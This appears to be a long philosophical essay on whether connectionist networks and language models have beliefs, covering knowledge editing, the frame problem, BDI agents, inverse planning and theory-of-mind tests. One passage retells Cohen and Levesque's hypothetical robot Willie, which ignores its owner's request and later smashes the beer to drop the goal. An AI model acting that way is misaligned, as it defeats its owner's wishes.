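The argument starts from a claim about folk psychology that Ramsey, Stich and Garon called propositional modularity. On this claim, beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, help to cause behaviour and other attitudes, and are "functionally discrete", so that one can appear, disappear or have effects without the rest. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He could never have had this belief without knowing about cars and keys, but according to common sense he can lose it by itself.

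In their example about action, Ramsey and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do either at her office, and she goes there. According to common sense, she may have gone only because she wanted to see her assistant, even though she also wanted to send e-mail. Had the assistant been away, the e-mail might have been reason enough. Davidson used cases like this to argue that reasons are causes. Ramsey and colleagues further concluded that if one desire can cause an action while the other plays no part in it, the two must be separate states inside her.

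The same goes for beliefs. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and according to common sense there is a fact about which he used.

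The argument depends on this expectation. If folk psychology required only that Alice wanted both things and went, a system that stored all its information in one lump could satisfy it.

### Sixteen statements, then seventeen

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to show how a network might store beliefs together rather than one by one. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. It learned to judge sixteen statements, ten true (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false (such as "Fish have fleas"). The input for each statement was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

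After training, the network's information lay in 73 numbers: 64 connection strengths from input to hidden units, four from hidden units to output, and a bias, or fixed adjustment, for each of the five hidden and output units. Every statement passes through the same four hidden units, and nearly every number adjusted in training helped with several statements. The three therefore argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part in its answer about cats. The network also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though it had met neither in training, which makes it hard even to count what it had stored.

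They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". They called the differences between its weights and Network A's "many and widespread", and no particular difference corresponded to the new statement.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Network B was a separate network, not Network A with one fact added. Training usually gives different weights when it starts from different random values, even with identical examples, so some of the differences may have had nothing to do with the added statement. The published codes also happen to switch on two input units for "Fish have eggs" and for none of the other sixteen statements. Someone could adjust the eight connections from those two units until Network B classified that statement as false, without changing its other sixteen answers. The added statement therefore has connections that affect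 no other answer. None of the original sixteen has such connections, and under a different code the added statement would not have them either.

Ramsey and colleagues had another objection, suggested by Fodor. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about. Networks A and B both store this information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but their weights have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. Pylyshyn's witnesses to the car crash had nothing physical in common either, and he took that as a reason to keep the intentional vocabulary.

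The argument applies to people only if their memory works this way. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) holds that nervous systems do not store digitally encoded symbols as a classical computer does. It also holds that groups of neurons can typically store only the kinds of information they specialise in, which suggests less mixing than in Network A.

### Does folk psychology care how beliefs are stored?

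Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that beliefs are inner causes and that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but she denied that this shows that networks lack beliefs. A scattered representation can still have effects, even if connectionist theory has no term for it, and Ramsey and colleagues had not shown otherwise. Geneticists, for example, say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and the gene has a distinct role in their theory. It still causes the disease even though the complicated chemical structure that makes it up may be of no special interest to a biochemist.

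On her "minimalist" reading, folk psychology covers what typically causes beliefs and what beliefs typically cause, but not how. Her evidence is that children are competent folk psychologists by about age six, yet nothing suggests they have opinions about cognitive architecture. Folk psychology could still be false. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs by remote control, the robot might behave just like a person, but beliefs of its own would not be causing its behaviour.

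In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan distinguished two readings of propositional modularity. It may mean only that something in the head makes belief talk true, in which case networks don't threaten it. Or it may mean that the machinery itself divides into parts that correspond to individual beliefs. Networks could refute that, but he saw no evidence that common sense claims it. We can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without supposing that the same structure is in each head. However, most of Bogdan's argument is directed at the claim that common sense is committed to thoughts with inner parts, which is stronger than the claim Ramsey and colleagues made. His argument does less to explain how Alice could have acted on one desire and not the other.

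Egan's reply leaves a similar gap. If one particular desire took Alice to the office, and no separate piece of her brain makes that true, something else must. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. Someone who dials 999 after seeing a crash would not have dialled without believing there was a crash, but would have dialled whatever he believed about cats. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, answered that the test fails where it is most needed. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the train belief was not a cause, even though he relied on it.

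This is a good objection to Clark's test, though a more sensitive test might survive it. Clouseau might have taken slightly longer if he'd had to fall back on his belief about the hotel, or given a different reason when asked.

It is also unclear whether symbol systems do better with beliefs a person is not currently using. Egan points out that people have too few inner sentences to cover everything they believe, so Fodor counted many standing beliefs as mere dispositions. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, treated all belief in roughly this way, as a disposition to use a representation in reasoning and deciding. Ramsey and colleagues had considered a similar proposal about networks, but objected that a network's dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

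### Separate states in the activity

A network's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, but the activity of its units changes with each question. "Dogs have fur" produces one pattern in Network A's four hidden units and "Fish have gills" another, so perhaps each pattern is a separate belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while a pattern of activity exists only when something triggers it.

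This rules out the patterns only as standing beliefs, so they could still be beliefs in use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which are usually inactive, from occurrent ones, which in a network would be found in its activity. Clouseau's inference requires occurrent beliefs, since the question is which of his standing beliefs he used.

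Patterns of activity also help answer the complaint that different networks have nothing in common. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) trained networks to classify colours, varying how they coded the inputs and how many hidden units each network had. They then measured the distances between each network's patterns for different colours. Two colours that produced similar activity in one network tended to do so in the others, even though the networks' weights could not be matched up.

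Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), offered a more direct counterexample, a small network in which one representation could be active while others that used the same units and connections were not. It is debatable whether the parts that acted separately were really distributed. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, raised a different worry. A pattern of activity changes gradually during training, and nobody had said when it starts to represent anything or what it would mean for it to misrepresent.

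Researchers can now look for separate states in much larger networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure in the representations of a wide range of models, but argues that they implement symbol systems only approximately. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found activity that stood for Texas between the mention of Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with activity that stood for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin.

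This is close to Clouseau's situation, because the model has two routes to one conclusion and researchers can investigate how much each contributed. If the method is reliable, the question that Ramsey and colleagues called senseless for Network A makes sense for this model. But the researchers traced the routes in a simplified substitute for the model, and they said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

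### Rewriting one fact

A more direct test of separate storage is to change one stored fact and see what else changes. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published the best-known method, ROME, in 2022. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms one after another. To find where a model stores the location of the Space Needle, they scrambled the words "Space Needle" in the input so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the model's original activity at one point at a time. Restoring it in the middle layers, at the last piece of the name, did the most to bring back the answer.

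To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method goes roughly as follows:

1. Record the pattern of activity that "Eiffel Tower" produces in one of these layers.
2. Search for an output from the layer that would make the model say "Rome".
3. Change the layer's weights so that the recorded pattern produces this output, disturbing its response to ordinary text as little as possible.

A toy example shows why the last step is difficult. Suppose a layer represents each landmark by two numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means the landmark is in Paris, and a negative total means it is in Rome.

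| Landmark | Total with weights 1 and 0.5 | After the smallest edit (−1 and 0.5) | After an edit that protects the Louvre (−1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Louvre (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Notre-Dame (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The smallest edit that makes the network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also makes it place the Louvre there, because their patterns overlap. A more careful edit keeps the Louvre in Paris but changes the total for Notre-Dame. With only two weights, no edit can relocate the tower without changing the total for the Louvre or Notre-Dame. Real layers have far more weights, but they also have to store far more facts.

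### Whether the edit stays local and its consequences follow

Early results seemed to support separate storage. After a ROME edit to the 2019 model GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for about 96 per cent of rephrased questions. On questions about similar subjects, the model preferred the true answer 75 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent before the edit. But in 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a smaller version of GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome, and found that just mentioning the Louvre could make the model associate Barack Obama with Rome.

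The editing methods had more trouble with the consequences of a new fact. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) made a test of this with 5,000 edits. If a model learns that a man has another son, for example, it should also change its answer about who that son's siblings are. The methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found the same year that edited models could usually repeat a new fact but did very badly on questions that combined it with another fact.

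More recent work has cast doubt on even the basic success of editing. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that many earlier tests had fed the model the beginning of the correct answer while it was answering. When the models had to produce whole answers unaided, edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. Making a thousand edits in a row ruined the models.

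Chenhui Hu and colleagues (2025) traced the interference between successive edits to the kind of overlap shown in the toy example, which they found in every model they examined. Kento Nishi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on made-up facts about entities arranged in a ring. An edit that contradicted the ring also distorted how the model represented other entities, and the distortion was greater the farther the edit moved an entity.

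Junfeng Fang and colleagues had more success in the same year with AlphaEdit, a method that restricts each change to directions that leave a large sample of existing knowledge unchanged, like the edit that protects the Louvre. It handled up to 3,000 edits much better than earlier methods did. Its success shows that an engineer can often find a change that affects one fact and few others, but not that the network stored that fact separately beforehand.

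### Finding a fact and changing it

If a model stored each fact in its own place, that should be the best place to edit it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023. They found that some layers were better for editing than others, but knowing where Meng's method had located a given fact barely improved predictions of whether an edit would work. An edit may therefore override a fact without changing how the model originally stored it.

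Later results are mixed. Phillip Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where a model first retrieves a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. Edits there held up better when the question's format changed, and were harder to undo by further training, than edits at places chosen by their effect on the output. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how to make models forget things, and found that no fixed set of weights had to change for the forgetting to work. Locating a fact probably helps if researchers identify the right step in its retrieval, but this is far from showing that each fact is stored in its own place. Most of these experiments used open models with a few billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have, and larger models may store facts more or less separately.

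Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden but discrete way of storing propositions would seriously undermine their argument. In the editing experiments, some edits change one of a language model's answers and leave most others alone, which suggests that these models are less thoroughly mixed than Network A seemed to be. But information can't be deleted from them as cleanly as a line from a list. Failed edits are weak evidence against separate beliefs, because the editing tool may be imprecise. Folk psychology also doesn't require a belief to have all its expected consequences. Ramsey and colleagues noted that Henry can believe the keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching the bedroom.

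A library catalogue meets part of the standard, because a clerk can correct one card without touching the others, but the catalogue doesn't believe what is on its cards. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model's internal states may store information without being knowledge, and that even minds with beliefs have representations that are not beliefs. A person can represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome because she is imagining it there, or because she remembers a film set there. To count as her belief, the representation would have to guide what she does when she wants to see the tower, for example by leading her to travel to Italy. Editing experiments seldom test this, because researchers mostly ask the model questions without giving it a goal.

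## Attempts to write folk psychology down and run it, from 1983

A stored fact is useful only if a system finds it when it is relevant. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that nobody knew how a computer could do this in general, and he still thought so in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). This conclusion was awkward for Fodor, the leading defender of the idea that thinking is computation. He expected computation to explain systems such as early vision, which draw on a limited stock of information, but he doubted that it could explain how people decide what to believe and do, which is mostly what folk psychology is about.

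### The frame problem

Anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else she is trying to work out, a feature of thinking that Fodor called isotropy. Suppose a woman comes home and finds she has lost her key. Chater and Pickering, in *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind* (1997), mention that her neighbours' holiday plans may affect whether she should ring their doorbell. If they told her last week that they were flying to Spain on Friday, and today is Saturday, she need not bother. Nobody would have expected a remark about Spain to be relevant to getting into the house. It might also matter that her brother keeps spare keys, or that police are looking for a burglar in her street.

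A program could check its beliefs one at a time, but many matter only in combination, as the flight matters only together with the date. A system with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to check. Some problems need three or four beliefs at once, yet people often think of the right ones within seconds.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, but their puzzle was narrower than Fodor's. If the woman rings the doorbell, the door stays the same colour and her car stays where it is. A program that reasons by logic can't conclude this unless a programmer has stated it. At first, this seemed to require a separate statement for every action and every fact that the action leaves unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Fodor's problem, how to find what is relevant without looking through everything,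 was harder.

Fodor also had a more abstract argument, which Ludwig and Schneider (2008) set out in ten steps in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. The inner sentence has the same form in both cases. Since computation responds only to form, Fodor concluded that it can't account for the difference.

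This doesn't follow, because something with a fixed form can have different effects in different surroundings. A key keeps its shape, but it opens only some doors. Similarly, a program could compare "NO WIND" with what each plan requires, and find a conflict with sailing but none with driving. Ludwig and Schneider call Fodor's argument self-defeating because they think his own definitions show that one of its premises is false. But they distinguish this argument from the problem of relevance, and the example of the woman without a key still raises that problem.

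### Pickering and Chater's two projects

Martin Pickering and Nick Chater argued from these difficulties in 1995 that cognitive scientists can explain a mental process only if it does not draw on general knowledge. Folk psychology explains what people do by their beliefs, and a person's beliefs make up her general knowledge, so cognitive science and folk psychology never explain the same thing. If they are right, cognitive science is neither an explicit version of folk psychology, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had hoped, nor a rival that could replace it.

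Their evidence was the track record of artificial intelligence. A program needs the right information, and because of isotropy, a programmer who starts writing down general knowledge has no natural place to stop. The program must also reason in the right way. In ordinary logic, a new premise never overturns a valid conclusion, but the woman will stop believing that her neighbours are away if she hears that snow has closed the airport. Pickering and Chater thought nobody had found workable principles for this kind of reasoning.

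In *How not to demarcate cognitive science and folk psychology*, Morris and Richardson (1995) objected that Pickering and Chater had created the gap themselves by defining both fields too narrowly. They compared the simple problems of AI to the fruit flies that geneticists study to help them understand more complicated animals. They also pointed to programs that seemed to rely on a lot of knowledge, such as DENDRAL, which identifies organic molecules from laboratory measurements.

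Chater and Pickering replied that the gap lies between the problems that programs can solve and those they can't, whatever the two fields are called. DENDRAL works because identifying a molecule takes specialised knowledge and almost nothing else. Programs did much worse in areas like law, where everyday knowledge matters. One of the few legal programs in use made preliminary judgements on accident claims in New Zealand, which was possible only because legislators had changed the law to make it easier to computerise. Claimants could still appeal to a court, since the program sometimes made mistakes.

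This was a strong reply in 1997, but it depended on the assumption that a programmer has to write out all the information a program uses, whereas language models get theirs from text. If the woman asks a current model for help, it will usually suggest trying the neighbours, and it will usually drop the suggestion if she mentions their flight to Spain. So a program can use general knowledge, but it is less clear that this gives us a computational explanation of how people do it, because nobody can yet say in much detail how the network finds the relevant facts.

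### Logics for software agents

Computer scientists set out to build agents without waiting for a solution to the frame problem, but they found that beliefs and desires were not enough. A man who decides on Monday to visit his sister on Saturday does not reconsider the visit every hour, and he turns down other invitations for that day. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are more than strong desires because they settle what a person will do and shape later plans.

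Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to define intention in formal logic in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990). They illustrated the difficulty with a story about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but never brings it, because it has decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and it then brings a beer even after the owner has said "Never mind". After further repairs, the owner asks for his last beer. Willie fetches the bottle, smashes it and rolls away, because its rules let it give up a goal that has become impossible, even if Willie made it impossible.

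Cohen and Levesque based their account of intention on what they called a persistent goal. Roughly, an agent has the persistent goal of delivering a beer if it meets these conditions:

- It believes that it has not delivered the beer yet.
- It wants to have delivered it at some later time.
- It will go on wanting this until it believes that it has succeeded or that it never can.

They also let a goal depend on a reason, such as the owner still wanting the beer, so that Willie can stop when the owner changes his mind. They required an agent's goals to be consistent, so Willie can't aim to smash a bottle that it still aims to deliver.

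The definition also separates what people intend from what they expect. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt, but he has no persistent goal of being in pain, since he would happily accept an anaesthetic.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a rival logic in 1991. They treated belief, desire and intention as three separate basic notions, and researchers still call programs designed this way BDI agents. Their logic lets a designer choose how firmly an agent keeps its intentions. One kind of agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, while another also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. Colleagues of Rao and Georgeff used the approach in a system for managing air traffic, which they tried out at Sydney airport with a software agent for each arriving aircraft.

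These logics are highly idealised. In the standard versions, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which is the difficulty Newell had with chess players. Working BDI programs avoid this by doing very little deduction. A programmer writes a library of plans and labels each with its goal and the conditions for using it. The program then picks a plan that fits its current goals and beliefs. This is a larger version of the toy program that dials 911, and it shows that engineers can build useful programs on the belief-desire generalisation. But the programmer has decided in advance which facts can matter to which plan. Pickering and Chater could accept all of this, because an airport is about as closed a world as these programs could be used in.

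### One axiom, step by step

Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, of the University of Southern California, tried to write down how people ordinarily think the mind works. They started from strategies that people use in many areas of life rather than from philosophers' examples. Gordon collected these strategies and identified the concepts needed to describe them, 635 of which were psychological. Gordon and Hobbs's 2017 book on the project contains about 1,400 axioms, in 29 theories of psychology and 16 background theories about things such as time and causes.

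Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2010), build up their version of the belief-desire generalisation in stages. Take someone who wants the light on:

1. They begin with the rule that if a person has a goal, and something causes that goal to come about, then she has that thing as a goal too. Flipping the switch causes the light to go on, so she wants to flip the switch.
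2. This is wrong if she doesn't know about the switch. So they require her to believe that flipping it would turn on the light. The belief may be false, in which case she will want to flip a switch that does nothing.
3. They add that her wanting the light on *causes* her to want to flip the switch.
4. They label flipping the switch a "subgoal" of having the light on.
5. The rule still has exceptions, since she could use a lamp or ask someone else. So they add one more condition, which they write as "(etc)".

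The last condition is a ceteris paribus clause. Hobbs and Gordon give each axiom its own "(etc)", which a program can assume holds in a particular case. To interpret what somebody does, the program searches for a set of assumptions that would account for it. Each assumption carries a penalty, so an explanation that needs many is worse than one that needs few. This partly answers the charge that such generalisations are empty, but how well it does so depends on the penalties, which somebody has to choose.

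The axioms can also distinguish trying to achieve a goal from bringing it about. Suppose Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to the grocery, where Chris happens to be shopping. The drive will bring about the meeting, but Pat is not trying to meet Chris, because he doesn't know Chris is there. Hobbs and Gordon therefore say that a person tries to achieve a goal only if having a subgoal causes her to act on it. This is close to Davidson's point that someone can have a reason for an action and not act for that reason. Hobbs and Gordon also distinguish success from luck. If a student studies for the final exam and gets zero, but passes because the professor gives everyone an A as a protest, the student has not succeeded in passing.

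In Stich and Ravenscroft's terms, Hobbs and Gordon offer a systematic version of what people accept about minds, most of which could be wrong. Hobbs and Gordon make no claim about the mechanisms by which goals affect behaviour.

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. Most viewers described it as a story about characters who chased, hid and fought. Gordon (2016), in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, tested a program on 100 multiple-choice questions about scenes of this kind, and it answered 91 correctly. He wrote its 252 axioms by hand and estimated their probabilities by intuition. The questions used a fixed logical vocabulary, so the program did not have to interpret images. The result was good, but these scenes are much simpler than ordinary human life. Gordon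 and Hobbs (2017), in *Formalizing Commonsense Psychology*, acknowledge that progress in this field has been slow, partly because someone has to write down the millions of facts that people know and use.

### Planning in reverse

A different way to run folk psychology starts with a planning program. Given a person's beliefs and desires, the program calculates how likely she is to take each action, assuming that people usually choose actions that get them what they want with little effort. An observer sees the action and has to infer the beliefs and desires behind it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by running a planner in reverse, using Bayes' rule. This means multiplying how plausible each hypothesis about the person's beliefs and desires was beforehand by how likely it made the observed action, then scaling the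 results so they add up to one.

In their first experiment, sixteen people watched a figure move through simple mazes with three possible goals. The film paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The best version of the model, which allowed for the figure to change goals on the way, correlated with the average ratings at more than 0.9.

That experiment involved only goals. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to cases where the observer also has to infer what the person believes. Sixteen people watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. A building hid the second space from where he started. After each animation, they rated how much he liked each of three kinds of food and what he had expected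 to find in the hidden space. The model's correlation with their average ratings was about 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Versions that left out the student's beliefs, or the effort of walking, fitted the ratings much less well.

Here is a simplified case. A student walks past an open Korean truck to look round the corner. Suppose there are only three hypotheses about her, and we give them the following numbers:

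| Hypothesis | Plausibility beforehand | Chance that she would walk past | Product | Plausibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers Korean food | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| She prefers Lebanese food and expects that truck round the corner | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| She prefers Lebanese food and does not expect the truck there | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.275, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Her walking past is evidence about both a desire and a belief. We now think she very likely prefers Lebanese food. If she does, she probably expects to find it, because otherwise she would have had little reason to keep walking.

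The model assigns numerical probabilities, so observations can count against it, and it leaves no room to keep adding excuses, as Churchland's colleague with the umbrella could. But somebody has to supply the hypotheses. Suppose the student looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and walks back to the Korean one, and that the probability of her doing this is 0.9 if she prefers Korean food and 0.05 under each of the other two hypotheses. The model now gives a probability of 0.8 to her preferring Korean food. That is the best of the hypotheses it was given, but it doesn't explain why she walked round the corner.

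When participants in the 2017 study saw a film like this, they tended to conclude instead that the student had been hoping for the Mexican truck, which was not there that day. Baker and colleagues' model reached the same conclusion because they had put Mexican food on the list. A passer-by could also wonder whether the student was looking for a friend or had gone to see how long the queue was. Bayes' rule provides no way to come up with such ideas. Chater and Pickering had noticed a similar limit in a model of reasoning that Chater had helped to develop. People's general knowledge determines how plausible they find a rule, but the model takes the plausibility figures as given.

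The high correlations show that the model is good at predicting what people say about a cartoon student, who has no desires. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people have something like a theory of rational action, but they do not show that the theory is true. The correlations also use average ratings from small groups, which can look tidier than any one person's judgements.

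Some researchers have recently used language models to fill the gap. In 2025, Lionel Wong and colleagues had a language model read a description of a situation, pick out what seemed relevant and write a small probabilistic model to fit. An ordinary inference program then ran it. On stories about sporting contests, the combination matched people's judgements better than the language model did alone. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) develops the related idea that people's theories of mind are like small programming languages, each made for one kind of job. In Wong's system, the language model picks out what is relevant, the step Fodor thought nobody understood, and it is still hard to say how it does this. But readers can inspect the probabilistic model it writes to see which hypotheses that model covers.

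### Prediction without generalisations

One can also train a network to predict people directly, without an explicit model. In July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They tested it on participants whose data they had held back. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the models psychologists had designed for that task. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, such as by replacing spaceships with flying carpets.

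Centaur illustrates Cummins's distinction between predicting and explaining. It may predict behaviour better than any theory in psychology, but nobody can read a belief-desire generalisation off its billions of weights. Binz and colleagues suggested using it to guide the development of theories. In one case, they looked for choices that Centaur could predict but an explicit theory could not, and used these to improve the theory.

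Critics have doubted that Centaur models human thinking at all. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks, or replaced them with an order to choose the same option every time. A model that understood the task should have changed its answers, but Centaur often kept predicting the original participants' choices, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in their earlier choices. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had it take part in experiments without a real person's choices to follow, and its behaviour differed from people's in important ways.

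The predictions still stand, but these criticisms limit their use. Folk psychology lets us predict what the woman with the umbrella will do if a colleague tells her the rain has stopped. If Liu and Ding are right, Centaur may be unreliable in cases like this, where new information gives people a reason to break their previous pattern.

### Language models on other people's minds

Ordinary language models also make predictions about people, and psychologists have tested them with tasks first designed for children. The classic one comes from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who in 1983 told children about a boy called Maxi. He puts his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where the chocolate is now. Older children usually say that he will look where he left it. Psychologists call the ability to reason in this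 way theory of mind. (A model could have it without having beliefs of its own.)

Early results were mixed. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the tasks could make an earlier model fail. For example, it predicted that someone looking at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" would believe the bag contained chocolate.

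Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, thought it was a mistake to count correct answers. A theory of mind is a theory, so it should apply equally well to different subjects, and it should lead to the same conclusions whether one reasons from mental states to actions or from actions to mental states. They wrote 243 versions of a story about a man called Jason who wants fruit and has a box next to him and a basket about fifty steps away. The versions differ in what he likes, what he thinks each container holds, and what it really holds. They then wrote a matching set about a film festival, where action and romance replace apples and oranges, and films starting in 5 and 90 minutes replace the near and far containers.

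Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers in the fruit stories agreed with a simple model of human reasoning 87 per cent of the time. Always choosing the box would have given 85 per cent agreement, but GPT-4o did sometimes send Jason across the room when he had good reason to go. In the film stories, agreement fell to 60 per cent. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer from a choice what Jason believed or liked. Its conclusions about beliefs had a correlation of 0.78 between the two settings, but for desires the correlation was only 0.18.

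To test consistency, they checked whether GPT-4o would predict the original choice from the mental states it had inferred. In the fruit stories, it did so for 78 per cent of inferences about beliefs, 58 per cent of those about desires and 56 per cent of those about both together. In the film stories, the figures were between 81 and 89 per cent. There were only two possible choices, so random guessing would be right half the time, and these scores are poor for a system that is supposed to be using a single theory.

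This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o had no unified theory of mind, but the study has weaknesses. A sensible person might treat waiting 85 minutes for a film differently from walking fifty steps. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately measured GPT-4o against near-perfect consistency, so the study does not show how far people would fall short of the same standard. They also took the model's first word as its answer, without letting it reason beforehand. They tested the May 2024 version in November 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models.

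Newer models do better on many tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links the improvement to models that reason at length before they answer, which are less likely to make mistakes when a story is changed. In *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to state what characters believe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 out of 100 on one measure for false-belief stories, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 55. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) argues that language models use partly shared internal machinery to handle other people's mental states and the implied meanings of remarks. That would be surprising if models had only separate tricks, though shared machinery need not amount to a theory.

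Using an understanding of someone's mind is harder than answering questions about it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associating cues with behaviour from understanding mental states as causes, which a person needs to plan how to change somebody's mind. An earlier study by some of the same researchers asked people and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, to persuade a simulated listener by choosing which facts to reveal. People did better than the model when they had to find out what the listener knew and wanted, but the model did better when this information was given at the start. The 2026 paper concludes that models can persuade people without planning based on a causal understanding of their mental states.

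A correct answer can be hard to interpret, as a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. It used a harder version of the story of Maxi's chocolate. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it to a red one, then rearranges the containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. The researchers asked people and GPT-5 how likely Alice was to look first in each container. People put the chance for the blue one at between 59 and 71 per cent, depending on the version of the story, while GPT-5 put it at 80 to 85 per cent. About half of GPT-5's written reasoning referred to research on the subject, including remarks that studies show 80 to 90 per cent of people choose the original container. GPT-5 seems to have relied partly on published accounts of similar experiments.

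## What theories of belief say about language models, from 2022

A language model can predict where Alice will look for her violin without having any beliefs of its own. Philosophers had discussed machine belief for decades, but far more people took an interest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a dispute between those who credit the models with human-like capacities and those who see only shallow pattern matching. It traces the dispute to older disagreements about language and cognition, and Fodor, Dennett and Searle would recognise most of the positions. The evidence is new, though, because researchers can now examine and alter the internal workings of a system that talks fluently.

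### Does anything in a model represent the world?

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state with that content and the right causal role. On this view, language models have beliefs if they have such states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) asked first whether anything inside a model represents the world, and then whether models are disposed to act as believers do. On the first question, they took five conditions from rival theories of representation and argued that language models meet all of them.

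Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to propose legal moves. The researchers trained another program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the activity carries information about the board, as the first condition requires.

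If the activity merely recorded the list of moves, a powerful probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the board itself, even if the model made no use of the board. To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues altered the activity so that it stood for a different one, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. This meets the second condition, Fodor's requirement that representations have causal powers.

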